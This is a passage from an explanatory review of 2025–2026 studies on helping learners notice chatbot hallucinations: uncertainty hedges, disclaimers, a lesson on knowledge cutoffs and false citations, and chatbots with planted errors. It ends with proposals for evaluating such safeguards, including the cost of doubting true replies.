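In a follow-up to their first study, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested one chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply and another that wrote shorter replies (*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*).

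Learners were less likely to adopt wrong answers from the chatbot that always sounded uncertain, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot. A hedge in every reply does not help a learner decide which replies to check, because if 7% of replies are false, 7% of the hedged replies are false too. Learners who become more sceptical of everything will reject some wrong answers, but they may also ignore correct explanations.

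Shorter replies made learners better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not make them consult other resources more often. A flaw in an argument may be easier to see when there is less text around it, but learners still have to look up a false date to catch it, even in a short reply.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that standard disclaimers are ineffective even among well-educated people with technical knowledge. Its evidence is weaker because it relies on 52 adults' ratings of their own trust and of how much a disclaimer influenced them. It did not measure whether they read the disclaimer or checked anything. The paper recommends testing warnings about specific claims and measuring whether people start to ignore a warning they see repeatedly.

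### A lesson that changed some habits

A lesson takes more time than a warning but can explain when to be suspicious and what to do about it. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied a two-and-a-half-hour lesson in a summer course for high school students in June 2025. Nineteen of the 30 students agreed to take part. The researchers recorded what students did in a custom chat interface and used the students' written reflections to learn what they did outside it.

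Before and after the lesson, students did two tasks that chatbots without web access often get wrong. One was to answer questions about current events, which the model couldn't know about if they happened after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The other was to find ten sources for one side of a debate. The lesson explained both kinds of error and taught students to check a model's output against other sources.

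| Students, out of 19 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Described the knowledge cutoff | 1 | 16 |
| Took a precaution when answering current-events questions | 11 | 18 |
| Described how text generation can produce false citations | 3 | 18 |
| Submitted a list with no non-existent sources | 12 | 15 |

The lesson greatly improved students' knowledge of both problems, but it changed their behaviour much more on the current-events task. Three of the four students who still submitted non-existent sources had checked their answers to the current-events questions, so they evidently knew how to check but did not always do it.

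Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that effort explains much of the difference. Typing a question about a concert into a search engine is about as easy as typing it into a chatbot, but checking ten links is tedious. Students had also seen the right answers after the first current-events task, so they knew when the model had misled them. One explained switching to Google by writing, "Last time, LLM lied to me". The students received no such feedback on their sources.

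It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the lesson. There was no comparison group that saw the right answers without being taught, and the researchers tested students immediately afterwards. The second current-events task also had two questions instead of four. A student with a 75% chance of getting each question right would get a perfect score 32% of the time on four questions and 56% of the time on two. The shorter task could therefore explain some of the rise in perfect scores, from 10 students to 18.

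In the recordings, how often students checked a reply also varied with the model's wording. When the model simply stated an answer, students checked 3 of 16 replies with another source. They checked 3 of 6 replies that hinted at a knowledge cutoff, and 3 of 4 that recommended checking. When the model declined to answer, every student looked elsewhere. The numbers are small and the replies answered different questions, so this is only suggestive. But if the pattern holds, students are less likely to check wrong answers when models state them without hedging, as Sadi and colleagues found they usually do.

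### Children whose vague instructions triggered errors

Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 students between second grade and the end of high school build their own chatbots. Each student described the chatbot's purpose, personality and rules, tested it and revised it. The researchers arranged for some chatbots to give false answers:

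1. A language model graded the student's instructions on whether they were clear, specific and coherent.
2. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply so that it stayed fluent but became false.
3. Once no grade was low, the student saw normal replies.

The students could not turn this feature off, and nothing on the screen showed when it was active.

The study therefore built in the link between vague instructions and false replies, so it is not evidence that vague instructions cause hallucination. It could even teach students a misleading rule, since a model can also give a false answer to a clear question.

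One middle school student reported that the chatbot hallucinated less after the student added a rule telling it to "always double-check information". The student had no way to tell whether double-checking caused the improvement, because adding a rule could also have raised the grade for the instructions and switched off the planted errors.

In surveys, middle and high school students rated their awareness of hallucination higher after the workshop. The survey measured what students believed about their skills, using statements such as "I know how to check if a chatbot's answer is true". Ozturk and colleagues do not report how many planted errors the students found. Even after learning that a confident answer can be wrong, many students set their chatbots to sound highly confident, with an average setting of 2.6 out of 3 among middle school students and 2.3 among high school students.

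Middle school students designed ten of their 34 hobby chatbots to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student called two chatbots "pretty trustworthy" because both did what they were meant to do, although one was designed to be wrong. A survey that asks children whether they trust a chatbot may therefore measure whether they think it behaves as expected, rather than whether they believe its answers.

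A related project for young children, *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), let instructors decide when a talking toy made factual errors. Children then checked what the toy had told them against their reading material, where they could confirm any error. The activity does not suggest to children that their own instructions caused the error.

### What students and teachers report

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students to write about hallucinations they had seen, how they identified them and why they thought models hallucinate. The most common complaint was wrong or non-existent sources, which accounted for nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about particular problems. They point out that this may reflect what is easiest to notice, since finding a flaw in an argument takes knowledge of the subject and checking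 whether an article exists does not.

Some students used "hallucination" for replies that misread their question. One complained, "I ask something and it gives another thing", and another described models filling in assumptions that the user had not made. A clarifying question could prevent this kind of failure, but the students grouped it with invented facts.

In just over half of 96 comments about identifying hallucinations, students described judging by impression, looking for replies that seemed illogical, too long or too general. The other 46% described some kind of check. Most of these checks used lecture slides, websites or a test run of the code, but about three in ten relied on the same model, for example by asking the question again, which can't reveal an error that the model repeats.

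The students' explanations were partly right. Many wrote that models predict likely words. Some wrote that a model always has to give an answer, which is close to Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests that reward guessing. Others thought that a model searches a database and makes something up when it can't find an entry. A student who believes this might assume that a model is reliable on any topic its training data covers.

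Shoufan and Esmaeil did not test whether these students could detect hallucinations, but the experiments suggest that people may be worse at it than they think. All 19 students in Li, Liu and colleagues' study agreed before the lesson that models can produce false information, yet eight of them took no precaution on the current-events task. In the statistics experiment, learners were told to report problems and had the means to check, but still missed most errors. Shoufan and Esmaeil also cite research in which medical trainees detected hallucinations with 55% accuracy, and only 44% in complex cases.

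Learners' self-reports are sometimes right. In the maths trial, their ratings of the feedback's accuracy fell as the number of errors rose. But giving an overall rating is easier than finding the false sentence, which a student needs to do to avoid learning the error.

*Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* (Dang and Nguyen, 2025) examined both skill and confidence, but its results are unusable as published because the paper contradicts itself. For coursework, 211 economics and management students had to find errors in answers from ChatGPT. The paper states in one place that 20% of students failed to detect the errors, and in another that only 20% succeeded. The researchers later told a random half of the students about their classmates' low success rate and surveyed everyone, but only 43 replied. According to the text, students who received this information were less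 confident and more worried, but the results table shows the opposite.

Teachers can protect students without relying on the students' own skill. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025), in *Don't Forget the Teachers*, interviewed 23 educators and six people from different education technology providers between November 2023 and February 2024. The educators felt best able to deal with technical problems such as hallucination, because they could address these through their teaching. They worried more about wider effects, such as students learning less and teachers having more work, while the providers concentrated on the technical problems.

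A teacher who reads a generated worksheet before handing it out can correct a false date once for the whole class. Checking is much harder with a chatbot that writes a new reply for every student. In the LearnLM trial, tutors approved every message before students saw it, but that took 17 tutors for 165 students. Harvey and colleagues recorded how confident the educators were but not how many errors they caught, so the interviews can't show how well such reviews work.

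### What an evaluation of a safeguard should measure

A safeguard such as a warning, a lesson or a hedge should help learners reject false replies without making them reject true ones. To test this, researchers need to know which replies were false, which ones each learner doubted, what the learner still knew later and how much harm the unnecessary doubts did.

Suppose a student receives 100 replies, of which seven are false, under three hypothetical arrangements:

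| Arrangement | False replies doubted (of 7) | True replies doubted (of 93) | Share of doubts that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| A warning on every reply | 5 | 60 | 8% |
| A warning only on replies that a detector flags | 4 | 5 | 44% |

If each check takes two minutes, a student spends 130 minutes checking when every reply carries a warning, and 18 minutes when the warnings are selective. A study that counted only the errors noticed would leave out this difference and make the warning on every reply look better. A student who checks 65 replies and finds only five errors may also stop checking. Researchers would need to continue the test for several weeks to see whether that happens.

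Researchers should measure learning on a later test without the chatbot, because practice scores can depend on whether the answers a student copied were right or wrong. The later test should include the topics on which the chatbot was wrong, since an average over the whole course could hide a lasting misconception about one of them.

The studies cover these measures unevenly:

| Study | Errors shown | Errors noticed | Learning | Cost of false alarms |
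|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Song and colleagues, 2025 | Planted factual errors | Reports of errors | Practice problems | Not among the main results |
| Steinbach and colleagues | In none, half or all of the feedback | Ratings of overall accuracy | Test after each lesson | Not among the main results |
| Li, Song and colleagues, 2026 | Wrong chatbot replies | Detection and adoption of wrong replies | Mixed effects | Learners sometimes stopped using the chatbot |
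| Nagashima and colleagues | None | Not applicable | Test scores not reported | Extra hint requests and time per step |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | The model's own errors | Checks and wrong answers submitted | Knowledge questions and repeated tasks, straight after the lesson | Not measured |
| Ozturk and colleagues | Planted when instructions were vague | No rate reported | Students' ratings of their own knowledge | Not measured |

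Other experiments have similar gaps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies studies by whether they measured scepticism, checking or reliance on the AI's advice. In one study, some medical students received the usual warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the review lists reliance as the study's only outcome. If warned students followed less advice, they may have rejected bad advice, good advice or some of each.

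The best design would combine the strengths of these studies. Researchers could randomly assign students to see a warning or not, and randomly make some replies false and leave the rest true. They could then use the false replies to test whether the warning helps and the true ones to measure any harm it does.

None of the experiments described here deliberately gave learners true answers to questions they did not mean. Suppose a student asks a chatbot how to calculate a standard deviation, and it explains that you divide by n, the number of values. That is right if the values cover a whole population, but the usual formula for estimating a population's spread from a sample divides by n − 1. A student with a sample could check every sentence against a textbook and find nothing false. To catch the mistake, the student would have to notice that the question had two readings, and a warning that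 the chatbot can make mistakes does not explain how to do that. An evaluation should therefore include such replies and count them separately from false ones.
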